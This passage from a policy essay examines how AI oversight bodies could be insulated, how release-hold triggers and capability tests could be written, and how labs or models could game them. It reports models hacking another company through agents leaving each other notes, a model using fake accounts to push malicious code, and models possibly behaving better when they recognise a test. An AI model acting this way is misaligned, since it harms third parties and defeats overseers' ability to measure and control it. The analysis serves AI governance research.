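3. Politicians would find it hard to stick to the policy themselves.
4. The officials' tools work, and enough experts outside the body can criticise how they use them.
5. The officials won't have to make big choices about values, or about who gains and who loses.

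Tucker also wants the legislature to set the body's procedures, including those for emergencies, and to be able to question the officials in public.

AI oversight has the commitment problem, as the case of the honest overseer and the unsafe model showed. But it has no agreed goal as definite as 2 percent inflation, and American policy went from harsh to lenient in five weeks. Outside critics are also scarce because expertise in testing frontier models has increasingly moved into private companies, as Nguyen and colleagues observe.

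How far an overseer can be insulated also depends on its task. Counting how many hacking tasks a model completed requires almost no value judgment. Choosing the length of an ordinary hold requires a modest one, which a legislature can limit by setting a minimum and a maximum. Setting the pace of AI development for a whole country fails Tucker's tests badly. Yet according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), one bill before Congress would let the testing centre make companies keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". Whoever set those bounds would influence which companies survive, how soon patients get new medicines and perhaps which country has the stronger army.

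The democratic objection to insulation is that if the board holds back a model most people want, voters cannot remove anyone responsible. The board's expertise does not answer this objection, because two testers can agree that a model has a 2 percent chance of causing a disaster and still disagree about whether to accept that risk, and their training does not make either one's answer better than a layperson's. Cultural capture is also a risk, since board members who ignore ministers may still care a great deal about what their former colleagues think. Legislators may favor insulation because it lets them pass an unpopular choice to the board and then complain about the result.

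Defenders of independent agencies reply that the legislature wrote the board's mandate and can repeal it, so the board only prevents politicians from abandoning a goal voters have already settled on when they come under short-term pressure. That is a good reply for inflation, which most people dislike, but a weak one for AI as long as no legislature has said how much danger it will accept. This is a good reason to leave the acceptable level of risk to elected politicians, as the Commons committee wanted.

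However, the objection doesn't count against every protection in the table. Voters can't punish a minister for allowing a dangerous launch if they never see the test results. So a tester's right to publish strengthens democratic control, as do the budget and access that make the tests possible.

### The Supreme Court's limit, 29 June 2026

People designing an oversight body in the United States can no longer freely choose the rules for removing its members. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices competition and consumer fraud, and for over a century the law let presidents remove its members only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". President Trump dismissed two of them, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, in letters that cited none of those reasons. According to DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026),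 the letters said keeping them would be inconsistent with the administration's priorities.

In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for the president and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had allowed such protection. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to one president, so the officials who use it must answer to the president and, through the president, to the people. This is a version of the democratic objection. Cleary Gottlieb's *Humphrey's Executor Overturned* (2026) lists the FTC powers that decided the case for the majority, including making binding rules, investigating businesses and suing on behalf of the United States.

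The same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court voted five to four to leave the Federal Reserve's protection in place. The president had tried to fire Lisa Cook, one of its governors, over alleged false statements on mortgage applications, which Cook denies. The majority held that courts can review a president's reasons for firing a governor, that the reasons must be substantial, and that the governor must first get notice and a chance to respond. The interim ruling keeps Cook in office while lower courts consider whether the accusation is a good enough reason to fire her.

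The majority based the exception on history, reasoning that the Framers had wanted to protect a national bank from politicians and that the Fed resembles the first two national banks closely enough to get the same protection. Unlike an economist's argument from time inconsistency, this historical argument can't extend to other agencies. The Court also blocked an obvious workaround when it said that Congress may not give the Fed "additional regulatory powers that are attenuated from monetary policy" (quoted in Jones Day's *SCOTUS*). Justice Amy Coney Barrett, dissenting, asked whether all of the Fed's existing powers were close enough to monetary policy, and the majority left that open.

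### What is left of a "central bank for AI"

An American AI commission modelled on the Fed would set binding standards, investigate labs and block releases. Those powers closely resemble the FTC's, and the commission would have no early precedent like the national bank chartered in 1791, so a president could almost certainly dismiss its members at will, even if their statute forbade it. Congress couldn't give the job to the Fed either, because testing whether a model can break into a company's network has very little to do with interest rates.

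Congress could still protect a body that only tests models and publishes the results. The Court left room for agencies that exercise no executive power and declined to define where that power ends. But ordering a lab to hand over a model probably counts as executive power, so this body would need labs to grant access voluntarily or another agency to demand it. Congress might also protect lower-ranking officials, such as the head of testing. *Slaughter* didn't decide their status, though Jones Day thinks it could lead to arguments that presidents may remove them too.

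A president who replaces the overseer's head doesn't remove the duties set by statute. If a statute requires the overseer to publish every failed test within seven days, the new head must do so too. States have more freedom to protect an overseer from removal, because the decision concerns the president's power over federal officials. California could create an AI commission whose members serve fixed terms if the state constitution allows it and Congress doesn't override the state's law. According to Hashim and colleagues, none of the three main bills in Congress would override stronger state laws.

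Drafters who write removal protection into a federal bill anyway risk losing the agency's powers along with it. Cleary Gottlieb expects litigants to argue that Congress would never have given certain agencies their powers without the protection, so both must fall. A bill can specify which powers continue if a court strikes down the protection. In *Slaughter*, Justice Neil Gorsuch asked whether Congress would have given agencies such broad powers had it known that presidents would control them. Drafters of an AI bill can ask that question before creating the agency, and give it only the powers they would trust any president to control.

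### Brussels and London

The EU's AI Office has the strongest powers but little protection from political pressure. The European Commission created it in 2024 inside its digital policy department and can reorganise it. EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from any government, which protects the office from member states such as France and Germany. But nothing similar protects it from the commissioners themselves, who also want European AI companies to grow and may be negotiating tariffs with the United States at the same time. The European Parliament can dismiss the whole Commission by a two-thirds vote, but that would rarely be a practical response to the mishandling of a single model.

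Britain's AI Security Institute has no statute of its own, so ministers could redirect or close it. So far, it has still published awkward results. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, notes that it received OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before launch, found a universal jailbreak (one that works on almost any forbidden request) and published the finding. Parliament could give it protected terms and a fixed budget, much as it gave the Bank of England control of interest rates in 1998, and no British court could strike down those protections. A later Parliament could repeal them by a simple majority, but it would have to do so in public.

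### Five institutions on offer

Proposals for a stronger overseer differ mainly in who controls the people in charge:

| Form | Who can remove or replace its leaders | Can it stop a release? | Status, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry-funded standards body | Its board, under a federal agency | Only once review becomes compulsory | Proposal |
| Government office | The president | Yes | Three bills, none passed |
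| Private standards board with auditors | A foundation; regulators can veto appointments | Only if a law requires a clean audit | Proposal |
| Licensed private regulators | Their owners; the government can revoke the licence | If the licence allows it | Proposal, with relatives in two bills |
| Evaluators inside labs | Their own employer | No | At work in Anthropic; agreements at OpenAI |

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wants the industry-funded body to copy the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which American brokers fund and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises. Days after Hassabis published the plan in July, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal, developed with the Treasury secretary's involvement. Nguyen and colleagues think such a body is a reasonable answer to a real coordination problem, and industry money and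 staff could fill many gaps in testing. But they compare it to the credit-rating agencies that took fees from the issuers they rated before the 2008 crisis. They would spend lab money on shared testing equipment and none of it on defining what "safe" means.

Industry funding wouldn't necessarily free such a body from the president either. A federal appeals court held in 2024 that FINRA probably couldn't expel a broker from the industry before the SEC had reviewed the decision. A private body that could ban a model would presumably need a similar government reviewer. According to Gadinis, the reviewer in the Treasury's version would be a Treasury official, and the president could fire that official.

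Supporters of a government office want somebody with legal authority to say no. The Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, has proposed an office that could block releases, and the three bills would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before any advanced model is released, while Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with sponsors from both parties, would place government evaluators inside labs and let the Commerce secretary block a dangerous model. Most of its measures would take effect only after eighteen months, by which time a lab might have released four or five more major models. All three bills have the weakness that *Slaughter* exposed, because the president can fire the Commerce secretary at will. The Commerce Department also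 imposed the export controls on Anthropic in June.

Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, draws the opposite conclusion from *Slaughter* and would leave standard-setting outside government, as in international accounting. Professional bodies set up an accounting standards committee in 1973 and ran it as a club for a quarter of a century, until the SEC refused to recognise its rules unless it changed. In 2001 a new board took over, whose members gave up their firm affiliations and drew salaries from a foundation they didn't control. Since 2009 a group of securities regulators has been able to veto appointments. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the standards. For AI, a similar board would write the requirements and a corps of auditors would check that each lab had met them.

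The history of auditors is less encouraging. Arthur Andersen approved Enron's misleading accounts while earning large fees from the company. After Enron collapsed, Congress created a board in 2002 to inspect audit firms, and that board answers to the SEC. Even the reform of the standards club took 28 years and depended on a government agency withholding recognition, even though accountants had a fairly clear idea of what they were measuring.

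Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed another private form in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would set the outcomes it wants and license several private regulators, and each lab would have to buy oversight from one of them. Hadfield and Clark hope competition would lead regulators to invent better methods faster than a ministry could. MONITOR and FRONTIER adopt part of this idea by having independent verification organisations do the testing. The danger is that labs will choose the most lenient regulator. With five labs and three regulators, a regulator with two clients might lose half its income by failing one client's model.

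An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a remedy. Factories there had chosen and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. Esther Duflo and three colleagues arranged for auditors to be randomly assigned to some factories. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, and a second team sometimes rechecked their readings. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013) reports that these auditors were much more honest and that the factories then polluted less. A judgement about a model's intentions is harder to recheck than a smoke reading, but governments could use the same payment arrangement for AI auditors at once.

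### METR's desks at Anthropic

Evaluators inside labs see the most of any of these overseers but have the least authority. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The six-person team has company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto the team's conclusions. It can, however, require the team to redact sensitive information.

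That right mattered within three weeks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR was free to share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. This is a respectable reason, but it could be used to withhold almost anything interesting about AI research.

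METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, although they can't check the conclusions. Other evaluators could ask for the same right, for a neutral person to rule on disputed redactions, and for each redaction to expire after a year unless the lab justifies it again.

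In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire each work within an agreed scope and publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay could matter as much as a redaction if the report concerns an imminent launch.

### The White House Accord

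Labs will soon have more outside checkers, at least on paper. On 29 September the president and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training and deployment;
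- an internal team that checks those controls;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes problems.

The accord creates no legal duties, though its text allows that making the measures law may eventually make sense. The president called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks treated it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety.

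On 3 December the White House published dates for the companies' pledges. The companies are to form the internal team, hire an auditor and announce a roadmap for their technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January they are to have minimum internal standards, and they "aim" to hold a board committee meeting. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. In November the AP found that the administration hadn't said how it would monitor compliance.

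The dates are simple rules, and anyone will be able to check in January whether the companies met most of them. The labs have discretion over almost all of the substance. According to the extracts in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, the auditor assesses "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", and the lab decides how it intends them to operate. If a lab's controls allow it to release a model that completes up to fifteen hacking tasks, it could pass its audit with a model that completes thirteen. The lab also chooses the auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did.

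### If the official won't apply the rule

Weak insulation strengthens the case for rules. Suppose that, under pressure, a head whom nobody can fire shortens holds by 10 days, while one who could be fired tomorrow shortens them by 40. In the earlier calculation, the best floor is 60 days for the protected head and 90 for the exposed one, and the 90-day floor decides most cases. But a rule replaces only part of the missing protection. Even with that floor, the public's loss with the exposed head is 0.075, about eight times the loss with the protected one.

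Those figures hold only if the head obeys the floor. If the exposed head ignores it in a random half of cases, the loss rises to 0.117, halfway between the loss when the floor is obeyed and the loss under full discretion. A real official would probably ignore it when the lab and the president cared most.

American officials have set aside a clear rule before. In 2024 Congress banned TikTok from American app stores unless its Chinese owner sold it by 19 January 2025, and the Supreme Court upheld the law two days before the deadline. The new president told the Justice Department not to enforce it, and kept renewing that instruction until the owner completed a deal for the American business a year later. The deadline was a fixed date that left nothing to interpret, but only the attorney general, who works for the president, could sue under the law.

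Courts rarely force an agency to act. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that judges should normally not review an agency's decision not to enforce, unless Congress has given the agency guidelines to follow. In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), it held that a court can order only a specific step that the law requires. Under that test, a court could not enforce a duty to "manage AI risk", but it could probably enforce a duty to send a letter blocking release when a model completes ten tasks, if someone with a concrete injury sued.

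Congress can also let others enforce the rule against the lab. Under federal antitrust law, state attorneys general and injured companies can sue even if the Justice Department does nothing. An AI statute could make it unlawful to release a model that completed ten tasks, even if the overseer has not ordered a hold, and let states and injured parties sue. Rival labs would be tempted to sue just to harass each other, so the statute might make the loser pay both sides' costs. None of these parties can sue over a score they haven't seen, so the testers should have to send each result to the state attorneys general on the day they record it, without asking the head's permission.

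## Writing a rule that can be checked

Before a court can order an overseer to block a model that completed ten hacking tasks, someone has to prove that the model completed ten. The ten-task rule would be hard for a judge to apply because it doesn't say how many attempts the model gets, what tools it may use, or who counts the completed tasks. Its drafters still have to define the trigger, name who measures it, set the consequence, decide what happens if the measurement fails, and publish all of this in advance.

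### Finishing the ten-task rule

Luck affects any test of this kind. A model that succeeds at each of the twenty tasks 40 percent of the time completes eight on average, but it will reach ten or more in about a quarter of test runs. A model that succeeds half the time averages ten, so the drafters would want a hold, but a lab that can run the test three times and submit its lowest count has an 80 percent chance of getting below ten. If the rule uses the average of five runs, the weaker model triggers a false alarm only about 3 percent of the time. Requiring every run to count also prevents the lab from submitting only its lowest result.

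The rule also has to specify what resources the model can use. The risks of an AI system depend increasingly on the software around the model and the computing power used to run it (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The same model might complete eight tasks if given an hour for each, and thirteen if given a day for each.

Whoever runs the test settles dozens of details that no rule will mention, such as whether to restart a task when the network drops. A lab that tests its own model therefore has the same freedom as a bank that calculates its own risk weights. The overseer's testers should run the tests if there are enough of them, which isn't certain. The think tank Third Way puts the American testing centre's budget at $15 million and considers that too small to assess models systematically. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a plan that OpenAI published in June 2026 and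 found that most of what the plan needed to work, including threshold definitions and assessors, did not yet exist.

The rule needs to be equally precise about what follows from a test result, because a score means little to a lab that doesn't know the consequence. OpenAI's proposed evaluator couldn't block a release, while the framework Anthropic (2026) published eight days later would have labs answer to a government agency with authority to act on test results.

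Measurement can fail even when everyone has done their job. In June, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper limit on the model's abilities, but couldn't find one. METR instead judged that the model probably couldn't reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, and said a more confident answer would need more time, tests and information. A rule that permits release only when a test shows an ability is below some limit would have stopped this model, while a rule that requires proof of danger to block release would have let it through.

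Drafters also have to assign blame for a failed test. If a missing result counts as a pass, the lab gains by giving testers a broken connection. If it always counts as a failure, the overseer can block a model forever by never testing it. A fuller version of the ten-task rule might read:

1. The overseer's testers run all twenty tasks five times on the exact version that the lab plans to release. Each attempt gets twelve hours and a published set of tools.
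2. If the model completes ten or more tasks on average, the head of testing sends a hold letter the next working day.
3. The hold ends when a retest with new safeguards averages below ten.
4. If the lab doesn't provide working access, the model counts as having completed all twenty. If the overseer's equipment fails, the overseer gets ten more days, once.
5. The overseer publishes every count within seven days, including those of models that pass.

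An oversight body can easily check a draft rule by giving it, along with the log of an old test, to two people who have never discussed it. If they disagree about whether the rule requires a hold, the trigger needs more work.

### Six triggers compared

Laws, proposals and company policies already use several kinds of trigger:

| Trigger | Where | Can an outsider verify it? | How a lab might get round it |
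|---|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $500 million in California and New York | Easily, from audited accounts | Build a powerful model before selling much |
| Training compute | 10²⁵ operations in the EU, 10²⁶ in California | Fairly easily, from chip and power records | Train a small model on a large one's answers |
| Incident clock | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York | The deadline, yes; the start, only from internal records | Look less hard for incidents |
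| Testing window | Up to 30 days before release, voluntary in the US | Easily | Change the model afterwards |
| Waiting period before a model helps build the next | 60 to 90 days proposed, 14 days at Anthropic | Only from inside the lab | Describe the work as safety research |
| Capability test | Ten of twenty tasks, in the invented rule | Yes, if an outsider runs it | Train the model to the test |

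The facts that are easiest to verify are the least informative about danger. Accountants already audit revenue, but a start-up that has raised billions from investors and sells nothing would fall below a $500 million revenue threshold, however capable its model was.

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a lab uses to train a model, is a little closer to the point. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations. A lab can work out its total in advance. A common rule of thumb multiplies the model's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) by the pieces of text it trains on, and then by six. With 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion pieces of text, that gives

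6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 1.8 × 10²⁵,

which is above the European threshold and well below California's. An inspector can check the figure from the other end. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, at 40 percent of full use, reach 10²⁵ in about 29 days. A lab that ran them for three months and declares less has some explaining to do.

But compute measures what went into a model, and labs keep getting more capability out of each operation. Bullock, Arnold and Bernardo, in *LawAI’s comments on the Draft Report*, therefore want a law to name a capable body to regularly update which models the law covers. Compute is a sensible basis for choosing which models to test, but not for stopping one. The EU accounts for this limit by letting a lab argue that its model is an exception and letting the Commission designate a model below the threshold.

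The effect of a deadline for reporting incidents depends on when the clock starts. California gives labs 15 days, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's 72-hour deadline will apply from January 2027. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face. According to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI's researchers traced the incident to early May, when agents stuck on security tasks began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. A 72-hour clock would have run out in May if it had started with the first note, but perhaps not until July if it had started when somebody at OpenAI understood what the notes meant.

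The definition of an incident matters as much. Under California's SB 53, a theft of model weights or a loss of control counts as critical only if it causes death or injury, so a break-in that exposes another company's secrets may not trigger any deadline. Incidents can also be hard to count. The UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations when it tested Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but said they came from a few connected behaviours. Anyone writing a rule that takes effect at the third incident would need to specify whether related actions count separately or together.

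A reporting rule can reward a lab for monitoring its models less, because it then discovers fewer incidents to report. Drafters can limit this by starting the reporting period when any employee or contractor first records the event, and by also taking reports from victims, who, like Hugging Face, have their own reasons to notice a break-in.

Testing windows are easy to check against a calendar, but a lab can satisfy "up to 30 days" by handing over its model for one day. American officials reportedly told companies to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible, which leaves less room to alter a model after the test. However, the lab's own staff may then have used the model for months before any official sees it. Nolan reports that the government's plan would limit employees' access during the review, but that limit would not cover the earlier months.

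### How long a new model should wait

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the head of Anthropic proposed a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors without human involvement or understanding. A law would bar any significantly more capable model from helping to improve later models for its first 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. Anthropic will wait 14 days. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that safety and security work is exempt, and that Amodei calls the company's steps experiments, not permanent commitments. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) presents the gap between 14 days and 60 as a sign of investor pressure. Amodei says Anthropic's wait may grow, and that even a short one stops a new model from immediately starting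 work on its successor.

The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks 14 days is hopelessly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) assumes that six more generations of models would take Anthropic to the point where it could no longer stop its AI. Six waits of 14 days would then delay that point by 84 days. Häggström calls even this estimate optimistic, since it assumes no progress during the waits.

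In practice the lab would keep using the previous model during the wait. If the new model would speed up research by 10 percent, a 14-day wait would set the lab back by only 1.4 days, and six such waits by about eight days instead of 84. A 90-day wait would set it back by nine days each time. The waits would matter more if development became much faster. If every model has to wait 14 days before it helps build the next, there can be at most 26 generations in a year, or four with a 90-day wait. So Anthropic's rule would restrain a runaway process a little and ordinary progress hardly at all. Häggström wants the company to stop altogether, and no waiting period would meet that demand.

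The wait is also the hardest of the six triggers to verify. The lab judges whether a model advances the frontier, when its training ended, and which research aims at capabilities. Work that makes a model follow instructions better could count as safety or as product development. A cruder rule could bar everyone on the capability teams from using the new model for 14 days, and an inspector could check that in an afternoon from the access logs. (The lab could still move people between teams.)

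Smaller companies complain that rules for frontier models protect the firms already in the lead. Nolan reports that small and open-source labs fear customers will prefer "government-approved" closed models. The complaint is partly justified for any rule that imposes a fixed cost. Testing that costs $5 million takes 1 percent of revenue from a lab earning $500 million and 0.01 percent from one earning $50 billion. A thirty-day delay also hurts a company with one product and little cash more than it hurts Google. But the complaint is less justified for waiting periods, which slow whichever lab has the most capable model and give the others time to catch up. Amodei's proposals would cover only companies at or near the frontier, although a leading lab that helps to define "frontier" could still define it to its own advantage.

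### What testers could measure in 2026

Capability and safety tests come closest to measuring what an overseer wants to know, but their results were often too uncertain to carry a fixed consequence. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developers didn't intend. They agreed as a best guess, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

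This was a fairly light review based only on Anthropic's internal report. The company could have vetoed it but made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues say none of their conclusions changed. A rule that let a lab proceed whenever an evaluator agreed risk was low would have let Anthropic proceed because of a limit on the model's capabilities, and the next model might not have that limit.

A numerical threshold can be just as hard to check. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic put its central estimate just below two in the private version of the report and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026)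 agreed that catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

METR's own analysis of progress up to October gave a speed-up of about 1.9, but other assumptions about the difficulty of test questions gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them 12 times faster at their own work. That is a different quantity, but a careless drafter might easily write it into a rule. If a hold had begun at a speed-up of exactly two, both sides could have argued in good faith about whether it applied. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists a change to the company's threshold for automated research since the previous report.

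Models can also recognise a test and behave better during it. When the AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5 in July, the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to accept malicious code. Newer Claude models behaved better in the same scenario. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether improved training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement. The newer models would score better under a rule based on the number of attacks, whichever explanation is correct.

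A lab can make test results misleading even if the model does nothing to distort them. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) studies regulators who see only a system's outputs. It proves that such a regulator can keep out every failing provider and admit every compliant one only if any random mixture of failing systems also fails. Checklists of separate tests typically violate this condition.

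Suppose a rule requires a model to give harmful answers to fewer than 12 percent of hacking requests and fewer than 12 percent of biology requests. Model A gives them to 20 percent of hacking requests and no biology requests, and model B does the reverse, so both fail. But if the lab sends each request to A or B at random, the harmful share is 10 percent on both tests and the product passes, even though a user can still get every dangerous answer by asking repeatedly. The overseer could instead require the two percentages to add up to less than 12, but that would also reject a single model that gives harmful answers to 7 percent of requests on each test. With fuller access, the overseer could test A and B separately.

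### What a failed test is worth

The consequence of a test should depend on how often the test is wrong. Take 100 models, of which five are dangerous, and a test that catches 80 percent of dangerous models and clears 90 percent of safe ones:

| | Dangerous | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test flags the model | 4 | 9.5 | 13.5 |
| Test clears the model | 1 | 85.5 | 86.5 |
| Total | 5 | 95 | 100 |

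Only 30 percent of the flagged models are dangerous, so an automatic ban would be wrong more than twice as often as right. An automatic hold might still be worthwhile. If each hold lasts 30 days, the safe models are delayed by a total of 285 days and the overseer catches four dangerous ones. That is about 71 days of needless delay for each dangerous model caught, and legislators can at least debate whether that is too much.

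During the hold, a second team can test the flagged models again. If its test is equally accurate and makes independent mistakes, it will flag 3.2 of the four dangerous models and about one of the 9.5 safe ones. About 77 percent of the models that fail both tests are then dangerous, which could justify a much harsher consequence. The second test also wrongly clears the other 0.8, so the number of dangerous models missed rises from 1 to 1.8. If the second team uses the same twenty tasks, it may repeat the first team's mistakes.

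A pass lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 5 percent to 1.2 percent. That is useful, but an overseer that treats a pass as proof of safety will certify one dangerous model in every hundred it tests. For the same reason, a pass shouldn't protect a lab that later gets sued. Amodei thinks the same of compliance in general, in a passage that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes with approval in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

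Test recognition can make the test much less useful without an obvious change in the number of models flagged. If dangerous models learn to hide and the test catches only 40 percent of them, a cleared model has a 3.4 percent chance of being dangerous, not far below the 5 percent it started with. Yet the number flagged per 100 models falls only from 13.5 to 11.5, which an overseer would hardly notice. Saturation makes the test flag too many models. If every dangerous model and 80 percent of safe ones complete ten tasks, the test flags 81 models, and only 6 percent of them are dangerous. The ten-task rule would then be close to a ban on new models, and few governments would enforce it for long.

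All of this depends on how many models are dangerous. If 30 of the 100 were, the original test would flag 31, 77 percent of them correctly. An automatic ban that is foolish this year could therefore be reasonable in two years with the same test, if dangerous models become more common.

Nobody knows the real error rates for frontier models. An overseer could estimate how often its test misses a dangerous ability by having one team train models to hide that ability and another team test them unlabelled. If the testers catch 16 out of 20, the best estimate of the detection rate is 80 percent, but with so few models the true rate could easily be anywhere from 56 to 94 percent. Models trained to hide an ability may also be easier to catch than models that learned to hide it on their own.

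### Who may see the rule

Publishing a trigger helps labs comply with it but also game it. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that the White House had no plans to publish the framework it finished in August, although officials had gone through the draft with a group of companies that included Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Nolan's sources said that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that present national security risks, and that officials had not clearly defined either term. Under the president's June order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, and the tests behind that decision may be classified.

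There are decent reasons to keep some of this secret. If labs know the twenty tasks, they can train a model to fail them. A list of the abilities that worry American testers would also interest foreign spies.

But under the August arrangement, the public and most of the industry could not see the framework, while it was shown to the large labs, which have the most to gain from gaming it. The labs may not have seen the tests themselves, which would preserve some of the benefit of secrecy.

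Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. If one lab's model clears review in three days and a rival's takes thirty, outsiders can't tell whether the first was safer or its owner better connected. People had reason to wonder about this after the June order against Anthropic and the milder request to OpenAI. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which generally favours lighter regulation, expected something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than the previous administration's approach, and described the process as de facto licensing. With a published rulebook, both could have checked whether the two labs were held to the same standard.

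The framework also appears to leave out open-weight models, including the Chinese releases that most worry Washington. Submission is voluntary, so officials couldn't require it of Chinese developers anyway, but American developers of open models told Nolan they weren't sure whether they could submit theirs. A published one-sentence definition of the models covered would have settled that.

An overseer can make its rule public and keep the test tasks secret, as school examiners do with their questions. It could publish the pass mark, the conditions and the consequence. It could write 200 tasks and draw 20 at random once a lab has handed over its model. It could release old tasks after a year so that outsiders can judge whether they were fair.

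If even the pass mark has to stay classified, the overseer can publish a *hash* of the document that contains it. A hash is a short code computed from the text. It reveals nothing useful about a long document, but it changes if anyone alters a word. When the document becomes public, anyone can recompute the hash and check whether officials changed the mark after learning who had reached it. Officials could still have chosen the original mark to suit a favourite, so a court or a legislative committee should read the document at the start.

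### Starting with principles

Because the measurements are so weak, lawmakers might do better to start with broad principles, as *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett et al., 2024) argues. The paper contrasts a principle such as "AI systems should be safe and secure" with a rule that prescribes an exact testing protocol. The trade-offs are much like those Kaplow found between rules and standards, but rules also risk encouraging box-ticking.

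Schuett and colleagues assumed that the risks were poorly understood, that safety practices were new and that labs were best placed to improve them. They therefore recommended starting with principles, closely supervising how labs followed them, and urgently building up regulators' skills and staff. They expected the approach to become more rule-based over time.

Lawmakers have followed the first part of this advice more closely than the rest. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) set out principles that SB 53 turned into law a few months later, while leaving labs to design their own safety practices. Ziosi describes the law as a way to generate evidence for later policy, because acting too soon could entrench bad rules and waiting could leave people exposed. Since then, the details that have become more specific have mostly been administrative. New York set a 72-hour deadline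 for reporting safety incidents, compared with California's 15 days, and Amodei has specified a number of days for the wait between models. None of the state laws sets a test score at which a lab has to stop.

If Third Way is right about the testing centre's budget, supervision and staffing have lagged behind. Without close supervision, the lab decides what a principle means.

Ajeya Cotra, who works on METR's investigations, thinks the science is not yet advanced enough even to talk of verification (*Evidence about risk should be transparent*, 2026). She finds labs' claims about loss of control too imprecise for anyone to confirm or refute. Good results on alignment benchmarks may only show that training taught the models to game them. Cotra wants outside investigators to produce much more evidence and publish it with their conclusions, so that other scientists can form their own views and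 rival labs can copy what works. This would make better rules possible later, but investigators need labs' consent to publish, as Anthropic's redactions of METR's October assessment showed.

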